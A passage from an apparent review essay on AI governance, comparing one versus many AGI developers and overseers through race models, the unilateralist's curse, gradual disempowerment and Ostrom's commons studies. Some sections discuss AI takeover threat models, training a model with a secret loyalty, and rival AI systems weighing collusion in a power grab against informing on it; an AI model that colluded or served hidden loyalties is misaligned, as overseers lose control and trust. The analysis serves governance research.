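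Two other papers from 2026 also found that automated systems share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that when small models estimated quantities, answers from 30 of them would be worth only 1.65 independent answers, and that models of the same family were not detectably more alike than others. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the shared error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language models made many of the same grading errors as a different kind of automated judge. It could not separate the possible causes, which include similar training and disagreement among the human graders who set the standard.

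A majority vote suffers more from shared errors than a veto does. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, and nobody could have known which dissenter to believe. A veto avoids this problem because one objection is enough, but it also produces the high rate of false alarms shown in the table. The share of questions that every model gets wrong also varies. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3%.

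All of these figures come from short tasks with a known answer, and none of the studies tested inspectors or regulators. Human institutions may share fewer blind spots than AI models do, or they may share more if they hire from the same few companies and run the same tests. In either case, a second overseer adds most when it uses different methods and draws its evidence from different sources than the first.

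Economists and philosophers have studied a related problem called "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that employers who all adopt a more accurate hiring algorithm can make worse choices overall, because good candidates it overlooks get no second chance elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, later concluded that the common objections to monoculture fail and that the rest are not decisive. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found no grave threat to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

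Simulations by Kim and colleagues support both sides. In one, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model chosen at random for each firm. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people independently at random. But in a separate simulation, where each firm hired one person, applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. In oversight, by contrast, nobody gains when every overseer misses the same hazardous system, and one such miss can be enough to cause harm.

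### Concentrated power

Redundancy guards against honest mistakes, but someone might also use AI to seize power. Leibo and colleagues expect both people and AI systems to seek power, and they see the basic risk as one party, or one closely tied group, gaining so much that it destabilises everything else. Taking over a country has usually required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Someone who controlled AI systems that could do their work would no longer need their cooperation.

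Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note, describes how the first project to build AGI might come to rule the world. The project's board would decide whom or what its AI obeys. If that AI improved AI research so quickly that it soon far surpassed human abilities, the project could automate most of the economy, build an army and sabotage its rivals before they caught up. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete domination. Forethought calls this speculative. Progress might be slow, rivals might be close behind, and a government could take over a private company before the company grew too strong.

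If one project might become this powerful, it seems natural to want several. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares having one project with having several by their likely effects on racing, security and power.

Merging the Western projects would end the race among them, but Hadshar and Davidson think the gain might be modest. Teams inside one project can race as well, and regulation could slow separate companies down. Rivals also have some reasons to compete on safety, since they can expose each other's failings and may win customers who want safe products and can recognise them. Merging could either ease or intensify the race with China. With all Western chips in one project, the United States might get far enough ahead to be able to pause at the critical moment. But China might merge its own projects in response,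 and American politicians might find it hard to pause a project they had founded to beat China.

A single project would give attackers fewer security systems to break into, and it could draw on a government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably keep most thieves out, but are less sure it would stop China.

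Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and no competitor would push the project to sell its best systems, so it could keep them for itself. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president has time to deal closely with one project but not with ten. All of this would make a coup easier. Someone inside could train a model to have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person, and fewer outside experts would be in a position to find it. Boards and legal limits could formally restrain a single project, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring these restraints once it had enormous power. Rival companies are a more durable check because they would still exist after a policy change.

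They conclude that a merger is "probably net bad", but stress how unsure they are. They think getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than choosing between the two. They say they could be wrong if nobody can secure several projects well enough, if regulation fails to slow the race between them, or if someone designs a single project with effective checks. They also put the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, below 10%, and note that many others' estimates are higher.

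Critics think that much depends on that last number. Each additional project is another chance to build an AI that nobody can control, and thieves need to break into only the least secure one. If an AI takes over, it hardly matters how evenly people had shared power beforehand. Suppose that merging the projects would cut the chance of an AI takeover by 3 percentage points and raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 5. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should keep the projects separate, but someone who thinks a takeover is twice as bad should merge them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that merging is better on balance, but say they have not modelled it.

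The two dangers may also be linked. Someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust it with weapons and administration, and can't easily use people to keep it in check, which might make an AI takeover more likely. Concentrating power would then raise both risks, and the trade-off between them would be smaller than it seems.

Forethought's 2026 note responds to the danger of concentrated power by putting several governments in charge of one project. Forethought argues that if the first AGI project might become a world government, it is better run by a coalition of democracies than by one state or company, because the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. Forethought also argues that the arrangement should expire after a set number of years, so that the members can renegotiate it with more knowledge. Each country's votes would stay fixed, because otherwise a country could gain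 power by creating millions of digital citizens. Forethought presents these as reasons in favour of such a project, not as a full case for one.

A president or chief executive would find it harder to ignore partner governments than a board of directors, since governments have armies and some control essential parts of the chip supply. But a coalition of those governments would also leave fewer outsiders able to resist the project, so its members would have to restrain one another. Forethought notes that other countries could restrain a single state's project by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment, and that such threats would work less well against a coalition that included the whole supply chain.

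## Theoretical arguments against: races, lone actors and weakest links

Critics of spreading authority can point to several simple models in which disaster becomes more likely as the number of developers grows, even though every developer wants to avoid it. The cause differs between models, and an overseer can remove some causes more easily than others.

### Racing and cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

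A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, so the cut gains the team ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and that victory is now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and at that level no team can do better by changing its choice alone. (If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes complete precautions.)

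The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*). When μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. A team in a crowded race probably won't win, so it loses little by making its own victory more dangerous.

How many precautions teams take depends on what they know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, weak teams skip more precautions than strong ones. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. The runner-up can overtake only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than the lead. With enmity at 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead can keep its safety no higher than 0.2, because above that the runner-up would gain by overtaking. With enmity at 0.5, the same lead allows safety of up to 0.4.

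With μ at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. A larger μ makes capability matter more and risk-taking matter less. With μ at 5, enmity at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team rarely beats four others. But if every team's capability is public, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%.

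Overseers who published everything they learned could therefore make the race worse, because a public ranking of capabilities could intensify it. They could still inspect precautions without disclosing capabilities. The model doesn't include overseers. If inspectors were added and could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.95, the risk would be at most 5%, however many teams there were.

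The model also assumes that a single builder is safe. A team without rivals gains nothing by skipping precautions, so it takes all of them, and in the model full precautions never fail. The model can therefore estimate the danger that racing adds, but not the danger that a monopolist makes a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge in most situations, and also that they build trust, share technology and agree to take more precautions than they otherwise would in a race.

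### One developer who gets it wrong

Developers can also do harm without racing or disliking each other. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which several agents all want the common good and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one grazier, Thomas Austin, released a few, thinking they would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

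If each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them takes the step is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If each developer misjudges a dangerous step 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten developers takes it is 18%. Over three such decisions, the chance rises to 45%. The most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone, and is likely to be more optimistic when there are more developers.

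The 18% figure assumes that the developers make mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same evidence and reasoned in the same way, they would be wrong together, and the risk would stay near 2%. Variety among developers who can each go ahead alone therefore raises the risk. It helps among overseers who can say no, because overseers with different blind spots catch more mistakes.

Agents can avoid the unilateralist's curse by sharing information, by becoming more cautious as their number grows, or by deferring to a group decision. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, each of five agents has a 16% chance of misjudging a harmful step. If each acts alone, the chance that at least one takes it is 58%. If they follow a majority vote, the chance falls to 3%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, argues that the curse is not an inherent flaw of collective action,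 because rational agents allow for it. To do so, however, they have to know roughly how many others face the same choice.

A regulator could do the same job as the vote. If every developer needed its permission, and it independently caught 80% of dangerous steps, the risk with ten developers would fall from 18% to under 4%. But if one of the ten worked outside the regulator's territory, that developer's 2% risk would remain even if the regulator were perfect.

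Vetoes produce the same curse in reverse. When every member of a group has to agree, the most pessimistic one can block a good idea, as may sometimes happen in the United Nations Security Council. This is why the five overseers in the earlier example, each with a veto, blocked so many safe systems.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. Dissidents have often been right, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his colleagues. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession. One possible explanation for the dissidents' record is that people remember successful dissidents better than failed ones. Another is that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. In any case, most of those dissidents risked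 harm that others could survive and correct, so their record is a poor guide to steps that nobody could undo.

### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

Whether extra participants help depends on how their efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways individual contributions can combine into a public good. Suppose three people contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. If the sum counts, as when people reduce a shared source of pollution, the group gets 16. If only the best effort counts, as when several teams look for one cure, the group gets 9. If the weakest link counts, as when each person maintains one stretch of a dyke around an island, the group gets 2, because the sea comes in at the lowest point.

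The economist Scott Barrett later applied much the same distinction to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Deflecting an asteroid would take one successful effort, while eradicating smallpox required success in every country where the disease survived.

Safety research is closest to a best effort. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models and publishes it, the others can use it too. Like the earlier argument about parallel trials, this favours many researchers. It doesn't necessarily favour many builders, since a single builder could give outside researchers access to its models. The benefit also depends on everyone adopting the method, and if a single careless developer can do the harm, adoption is a weakest-link problem.

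Containment, which means keeping dangerous systems from escaping or being stolen, is a weakest-link good across builders, since a thief will target the least secure one. Defence is a mixed case, because one team can design a vaccine or a software patch, but how well it protects people depends on how many use it. Defence becomes a weakest-link good in a computer network where one unpatched machine gives an attacker access to all the others.

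Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and neglect best-effort goods more. Someone who neglects his stretch of a dyke gets flooded too, however well his neighbours maintain theirs. But when people need only one good cure, each can wait for someone else to find it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed the pattern in experiments.

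This helps pluralists only if all the developers want about the same level of protection. A developer who doubts that the danger is real will invest little in security. If nine laboratories want a security level of 9 and the tenth settles for 2, everyone gets 2, and the nine have less reason to pay for anything higher. They would do better to pay for the tenth laboratory's security, or to make better security a condition of doing business with them. *Transnational Public Goods (2001)* finds that suitable institutions can increase cooperation between countries on both weak-link and best-effort goods.

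### When almost anyone could cause a catastrophe

The examples so far have had at most ten developers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if millions of people could do great harm. Building a nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He imagines a world where a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. Governments there might ban research, confiscate materials and search homes, but some cities would probably still be destroyed.

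He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade.

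The argument depends on how many people have the means. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. If 10,000 people could make one, the chance that at least one would use it is about 1%. If ten million could, someone almost certainly would. Few organisations have the computing power to train a frontier model, but anyone with the right hardware can run a copy of an open-weight model. If some future model could give its user the means of mass destruction, releasing its weights would move the number of people with those means from the first figure towards the second.

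Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks complete protection against easy mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of everyone. Whoever ran that surveillance would hold the kind of power that people worry a single AI project would have. For narrower dangers, he suggests more limited measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that private buyers don't need their own synthesis machines. The equivalent for AI would be a small number of builders who let many people use their systems without handing over the models. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to limit who can build or copy the most dangerous systems, but it doesn't require a single builder or overseer.

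### Cooperation in small groups

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) examines when AI researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines, and its conclusion supports both sides. The model divides a population of 100 into groups, such as laboratories or university departments. Each member either gives up something to follow the guidelines or ignores them. Unless enough members follow them, everyone in the group risks losing part of what they have. Members tend to copy those who do better.

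Suppose that following the guidelines lowers a researcher's payoff by 0.1, and that if fewer than half the group follow them, each member loses 0.4 on average. A researcher's own effort matters only if exactly one more person is needed to reach half, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of this is above 25%. If each of the others follows the guidelines with a probability of one half, the chance is 37.5% in a group of four but under 18% in a group of twenty. In a very large group it is close to zero, so everyone leaves the work to others.

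LaCroix and Mohseni found that cooperation does better when it requires less sacrifice, when people think failure is more likely or more harmful, and when groups are smaller. They recommend voluntary agreements among small, decentralised groups, which is close to what Ostrom's followers would suggest. The finding on group size is also a reason to doubt that thirty developers would restrain themselves voluntarily under one large agreement.

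The recommendation works less well for catastrophes, because in the model only the group that fails bears the loss. If a failure anywhere harms everyone, dividing people into small groups creates more places to fail. The model also leaves out punishment, which is the main thing an overseer would add. LaCroix and Mohseni treat its results as tentative hypotheses to test against evidence.

### Competition that displaces people

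Even if no AI system escapes and no developer makes a dramatic mistake, competition might gradually take control away from people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI takes over these roles, that need disappears, and votes and boycotts may not be enough to keep these systems serving people.

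Competition drives the process, so no one has to choose the outcome or even want it. A company that has people check every decision may be slower than one that lets AI decide, and the same may be true of a country that keeps people in charge of its defence. If two companies start at the same size, and the one with less human oversight grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 5%, the one with less oversight will have 80% of their combined business after thirty years, even if the other never changes its policy.

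Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread between institutions through the same links that pluralists might expect to let the state restrain the market and public opinion restrain the state. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both laws and attitudes. They add that one institution may weaken itself by rescuing another. If a government taxes AI companies and supports citizens who can no longer find work, it protects their incomes, but it no longer depends on their taxes, while they depend on its payments. States that live off oil revenue show that a government can become less responsive when it doesn't need its citizens' money.

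This argument is more troubling for pluralism than the race model, because reducing the number of AI builders would not solve the problem. A single project could sell the same AI to every company and government in the world, and those customers would still compete by handing decisions over to it. Adding overseers may not help either if they also compete. A country that requires human judgement in its banks, for example, may lose business to one that doesn't. Only a rule that binds all the competitors, or makes human oversight cheap, removes the pressure to hand over decisions.

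Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios treat society as too passive. In his view, they include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements, conflict and sudden changes in how people regard a technology. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI alone could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider that people might notice and organise, but expect growing economic power to influence policy and opinion against them. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance and to doubt a smooth decline. Whether resistance would succeed depends largely on its timing, because a strike is a much weaker threat once AI can do the strikers' work.

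### Licences, agreements and the errors of a single builder

A government can limit the number of developers without reducing it to one. At the 2% error rate used earlier, licensing three developers instead of ten cuts the risk that at least one makes a mistake from 18% to about 6%. It also somewhat reduces competition and the number of independent attempts at a solution.

Developers who remain can change the incentives in a race by dealing with each other repeatedly. Suppose two developers agree to keep their precautions, and each gains 3 a year while the agreement lasts. A developer that cheats gains 5 that year, but the agreement collapses and both gain 1 a year afterwards. Each developer can expect to gain more by keeping the agreement if there is more than a 50% chance, each year, that the competition will continue into the next.

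Cooperation is harder to sustain near the end of a race, because a developer that believes this year's model will settle it has no future cooperation to lose and gains by cheating. Verification can make honesty the better choice even in the last round, if inspectors have more than a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time and reducing its gain from 5 to 1. Sharing the gains also helps, because a team that will profit from a rival's success has less reason to beat it. In the first column of the race table, halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk from 50% to zero.

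None of this prevents honest misjudgements. A single builder would make them too, perhaps more often because it would lack outside critics. It would have to be wrong 6% of the time to be about as dangerous as the three licensed developers, and 18% of the time to match ten. An error rate of 6% is plausible, but 18% is harder to believe. The models are therefore a stronger argument against having many developers than against having a few under strict oversight.

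### Would rival AI systems check one another?

If several developers each had a very capable AI system, the systems might restrain one another. One that tried to seize power would threaten the plans of the rest, and they might be better than people at noticing the attempt. This would work only if no system was far ahead, defence was not much harder than attack, and the others preferred resisting to making a deal.

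Whether they would make a deal depends on what each stands to gain. If people control 60% of the world's resources and two AI systems control 20% each, the systems would have 50% each if they took everything and split it. People could promise another 10% to any system that exposes a plot, which would leave the informer with 30%. If plotters lose everything when a plot fails, joining is better than informing only if the plot has more than a 60% chance of success. With five systems that control 8% each, a successful plot gives each of them 20% and informing gives 18%, so joining is better only if the plot is more than 90% likely to succeed. Having more systems makes collusion less attractive, and each additional member is another possible informer.

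But the systems may not be independent. If they are copies of one model, or if their training gave them the same flaw, they might all stay silent. Kohli and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share many errors on short tasks. That doesn't show that the models would share goals, but it weakens the assumption that models from different companies are independent guards.

People must also still be able to pay the reward for informing. The largest reward they can offer shrinks as their share of resources shrinks, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect that share to shrink even if no AI system plots anything. A balance among the AI systems might then hold without protecting anyone else. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals who kept the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland.

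## Field studies of shared resources and local services

The models discussed so far mostly describe what happens when nobody enforces a common rule. They can't show how often real people write such rules and keep them. The best evidence on that comes from studies of irrigation canals, forests, fisheries and city police forces, where researchers have observed many small organizations and can sometimes follow them through centuries of records.

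### How Ostrom compared cases

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) relied heavily on other people's fieldwork. Anthropologists, historians and foresters had spent years describing how particular communities used a meadow or a canal, but they rarely cited anyone outside their own discipline. Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University soon collected references to nearly 1,000 such cases, and later to almost 5,000. They chose far fewer for close study. Each account had to come from long fieldwork and describe the resource, its users, their rules and the results. The group then coded the accounts on a standard form so they could compare an alpine pasture with a canal.

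Ostrom discussed only some of these cases in the book. She compared institutions that lasted with others that were fragile or had failed. The youngest lasting institution was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. The failures included fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka. She counted a case as a failure if users wasted most of the resource's value competing for it, fought physically over it or depleted it. She strongly doubted that the lasting institutions were the best possible.

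### Taking turns in Valencia

Farmers around the Spanish city of Valencia depend on the Turia river because too little rain falls for intensive farming. Eight main canals carry its water to about 16,000 hectares, and more than four-fifths of the farms are smaller than one hectare. Eighty-four farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve written rules. The rules covered who had a right to water, how to share it in good and bad years, who maintained the canals, and what fines offenders would pay.

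When the river is low, as it usually is for part of the year, the farms along a canal take water in a fixed order. On his turn, a farmer may take all the water he needs as long as he wastes none. If he isn't there to open his gate, he has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops that need water most get it first, and officials decide how long each farmer may keep his gate open.

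Taking water out of turn could save a whole season's crop, but it is hard to do unseen because the next farmer in line is waiting nearby for the water. Guards patrol the canals, and the farmers elect the official who supervises the guards. The official must farm land on the same canal and can lose his post if he shares out the water unfairly. A court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral hears disputes without lawyers and decides them on the spot. The official from the canal in question takes no part in the decision.

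Surviving books of fines from Castellón, which had a similar system, record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 farmers each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, and compared these 25,000 chances with roughly 200 recorded cases, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate would be only about 3%, although the fines were a few pennies at most.

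Her explanation is that most people will keep a rule if they believe others keep it too, because nobody wants to be the only one who waits his turn. A small fine is enough to show everyone that cheating gets noticed, while a heavy one could turn a man who stole once in desperation against the whole system. This also helps explain why people monitor each other when each could leave the work to someone else. A farmer who watches his neighbours benefits personally, because he learns whether it is still safe to obey the rules.

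### Groundwater and the courts

Nobody knows exactly how Valencia's rules began. Ostrom could follow how people made rules much more closely in southern California, where she had studied the groundwater under Los Angeles for her doctorate. Cities, companies and farmers pumped from the same underground basins, and their legal rights gave them little reason to pump less. If they took out more than rain and rivers replaced, the gravel could compact and lose its capacity to hold water. Near the coast, seawater could get in and ruin the wells.

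In 1985, pumping an acre-foot of water (enough to cover an acre to a depth of one foot) from the basins cost about $134, compared with $240 for water brought in from far away. The basins also stored water for peak demand. Replacing West Basin's storage alone with water towers would have cost about $3 billion.

In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena sued the other main pumpers in 1937. The court asked a state agency to work out how much water the basin could safely yield. The pumpers then shared the same facts, and each risked an unfavourable ruling if talks failed. Nearly all of them agreed to cut their pumping in proportion. The judge made the agreement binding on everyone, and the state agency monitored it. Users of two neighbouring basins later negotiated their own settlements. William Blomquist, a student of Ostrom's, returned in the 1980s to the basins that she and a fellow student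 had studied. He found the institutions still working and the basins in much better condition.

The Californian users were organisations with lawyers and conflicting interests, not villagers who had known each other all their lives, which makes the case more useful for thinking about companies. But one court had authority over all of them, a great advantage that companies in different countries lack. The users negotiated the terms, and public bodies supplied the measurements and the power to bind anyone who refused.

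Ostrom's *The Challenge of Common-Pool Resources* (2008) describes a similar division of work in Maine's lobster fishery. State laws protect young lobsters and breeding stock and limit the number of traps. The fishers decide who may fish from which harbour, and they watch each other. Lobster stocks fell sharply around 1930 but had risen above their nineteenth-century level by the time she wrote, partly because natural conditions were favourable.

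### How fisheries failed

Public authority can also do harm. In the 1980s Canada had legal control of its coastal waters out to 200 nautical miles, and its fisheries department set quotas for northern cod. Local fishers in Newfoundland, who had made rules of their own before the government stepped in, feared that the stock was close to collapse. The department assured everyone that the stock was recovering, but its model of how cod reproduce was flawed and its data were incomplete. In 1992 it banned all fishing for northern cod in Canadian waters, and by 2008 the stock had still not recovered.

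In the Turtle Islands of the Philippines, outside conservationists worked with local people to limit the collection of turtle eggs, and the share of eggs left to hatch rose steadily through the 1990s. In 2001 the national government banned collection altogether but could not enforce the ban, and the local rules collapsed. By one preliminary estimate, the share of eggs conserved fell from about 80% to 40% in around a year.

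Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Ostrom noted that this cancelled the legal standing of local rules, while governments had neither the money nor the staff to monitor what people took. Forests that legally belonged to the state became open access in practice.

Local rules don't help, however, against people who don't need to stay. Crews on large, fast boats have stripped sea urchins from one coast after another, from Japan to Chile and Canada, to supply the export market, leaving each area before local authorities respond. They have no reason to care about their reputation in a harbour they will never visit again, and new markets can grow faster than a community can agree on a rule. Ostrom counted this among the hardest problems for coastal fisheries.

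### The eight design principles

The specific rules varied too much among the lasting cases to explain why those cases lasted. Ostrom therefore looked for more general features and found the eight principles that Garrido-Merchán later applied to AI. The eighth applies only to larger systems.

1. The resource and its group of users have clear boundaries. People who hold back can then expect to benefit themselves, instead of leaving more for strangers. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a law of 1483 stated that an outsider who bought land there did not thereby gain any right to the common pasture.
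2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more. People are readier to obey rules that they think are fair and that make sense for the place. Törbel has limited each farmer since 1517 to as many cows on the summer pasture as he can feed through the winter. Owners generally contribute labour or fees according to how many cows they send.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules. They notice when a rule stops working, and people with no say are more likely to start cheating when the rules become a burden.
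4. The monitors are users or answer to them. Each user can then keep the rules without fearing that everyone else is secretly breaking them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences. In some Japanese villages, a patrolman who caught a first offender in the common forest might simply demand money or sake, but the village could banish the worst offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Even a simple rule needs interpreting. If each household must send someone to clean the canal for a day, does a child count, and do four hours make a day?
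7. Outside governments accept the users' right to organise. Otherwise anyone who dislikes a local rule can ask an official to overturn it.
8. Small groups form part of larger ones. The farmers on one ditch can arrange their own turns, but they need a larger body to look after the dam that supplies every ditch.

The principles support one another. Farmers who write their own rules can choose ones that are easy to monitor, and small fines work better when people know each other's circumstances. Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that all eight were necessary. She later reported in *Reformulating the Commons* (2000) that robust institutions tended to have most of the principles, fragile ones only some, and failed ones very few.

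### Tests on other cases

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) published the largest early test of the principles twenty years after the book. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, they rated how well each of 91 later studies supported the principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Nine mainly theoretical works averaged 2.33, while the three kinds of empirical study averaged between 3.50 and 4.04.

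They also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures wherever the source was clear enough, and recorded which principles were present. They split three of the principles in two. The table shows how often each principle was present among the cases for which that information was available.

| Principle | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clear group of users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
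| Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
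| Outside recognition | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Small groups within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every principle was more common among the successes than among the failures, and the difference was largest for accountable monitors and a fair division of costs. More than a third of the failures had monitors, but these rarely answered to the users in the cases where the sources showed whom they answered to. In a pair of Nepali forests, local users paid and supervised the guards of the first, while local authorities paid the guards of the second. By the end of the study, people were beginning to take too much timber from the second forest.

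The principle closest to polycentric governance, that small groups should form part of larger ones, had the weakest support. Most successes had this feature, but so did 13 of the 20 failures, and its association with success fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The support may be weak partly because the principle is meant for larger systems. The evidence that local users can govern themselves is stronger than the evidence that layers of institutions help them do it.

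In 2016, Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis to find which combinations of the eight principles tended to occur with success in 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry. Rules that suited local conditions and a fair balance between effort and reward mattered in all three settings. Clear membership mattered more for resources that move, such as fish, while monitoring mattered more for stationary ones. Eight principles allow 256 combinations, so 69 cases cannot cover most of them.

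The number of users seems to matter less than theory suggests. LaCroix and Mohseni's model favoured small groups, and many field researchers have drawn the same conclusion. But Ostrom cites a study of 37 irrigation systems with between 7 and 300 users each, and a larger study in Nepal of systems with up to 475 users. Neither found that size affected performance. Another study found that very small forest groups were less able to protect their forests than medium-sized ones. Ostrom suggests that performance may first rise with size and then fall, since a larger group has more people to share the cost of guards but also more disagreements to settle.

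### Small agencies compared with large ones

Wai Fung Lam compared 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some governed by farmers and others by a national agency. After adjusting for differences such as terrain and size, he found that the farmers' systems did better on physical condition, water delivery in different seasons and crop production. They did so even though many had dams of mud, trees and stones, while foreign aid had paid for better engineering in the agency's systems. Villages weren't assigned to the two groups at random, so other differences between them could explain some of the gap.

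Elinor Ostrom had already made such comparisons in American cities. The reformers who wanted to merge local governments also wanted to merge small police forces, because they assumed large ones would be more professional and efficient. In 1970, she and her students chose three suburbs of Indianapolis that had small police forces and compared each with a similar neighbourhood nearby that relied on the much larger city force. They asked residents whether they had been victims of crime and had reported it, how quickly the police came, and how they rated the service. On most measures, the small forces did as well as the large one or better.

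Studies in Chicago, St Louis and elsewhere found much the same. A later survey of 80 metropolitan areas examined how dozens of agencies divided police work and found little of the duplication that reformers had complained about. Small forces could handle patrols well, while large organisations were better at running crime laboratories and radio communications, which small forces could use. *Governing the Commons for two decades* (Berge and van Laerhoven, 2011) describes the general finding of this work on local government as complexity rather than chaos.

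The police studies avoid one weakness of the studies of the commons, because the researchers did not choose the small forces for having lasted or succeeded. But people who move to an independent suburb may differ from their neighbours in ways that a survey misses, and some of the evidence is residents' opinions. Policing failures are also mostly local. The results are therefore evidence that having many agencies is not in itself a reason to merge them, but they provide little evidence about a task where one agency's failure would endanger everyone. The evidence on laboratories suggests, as Vincent Ostrom had argued, that the right size depends on the task.

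### Survivors, records and causes

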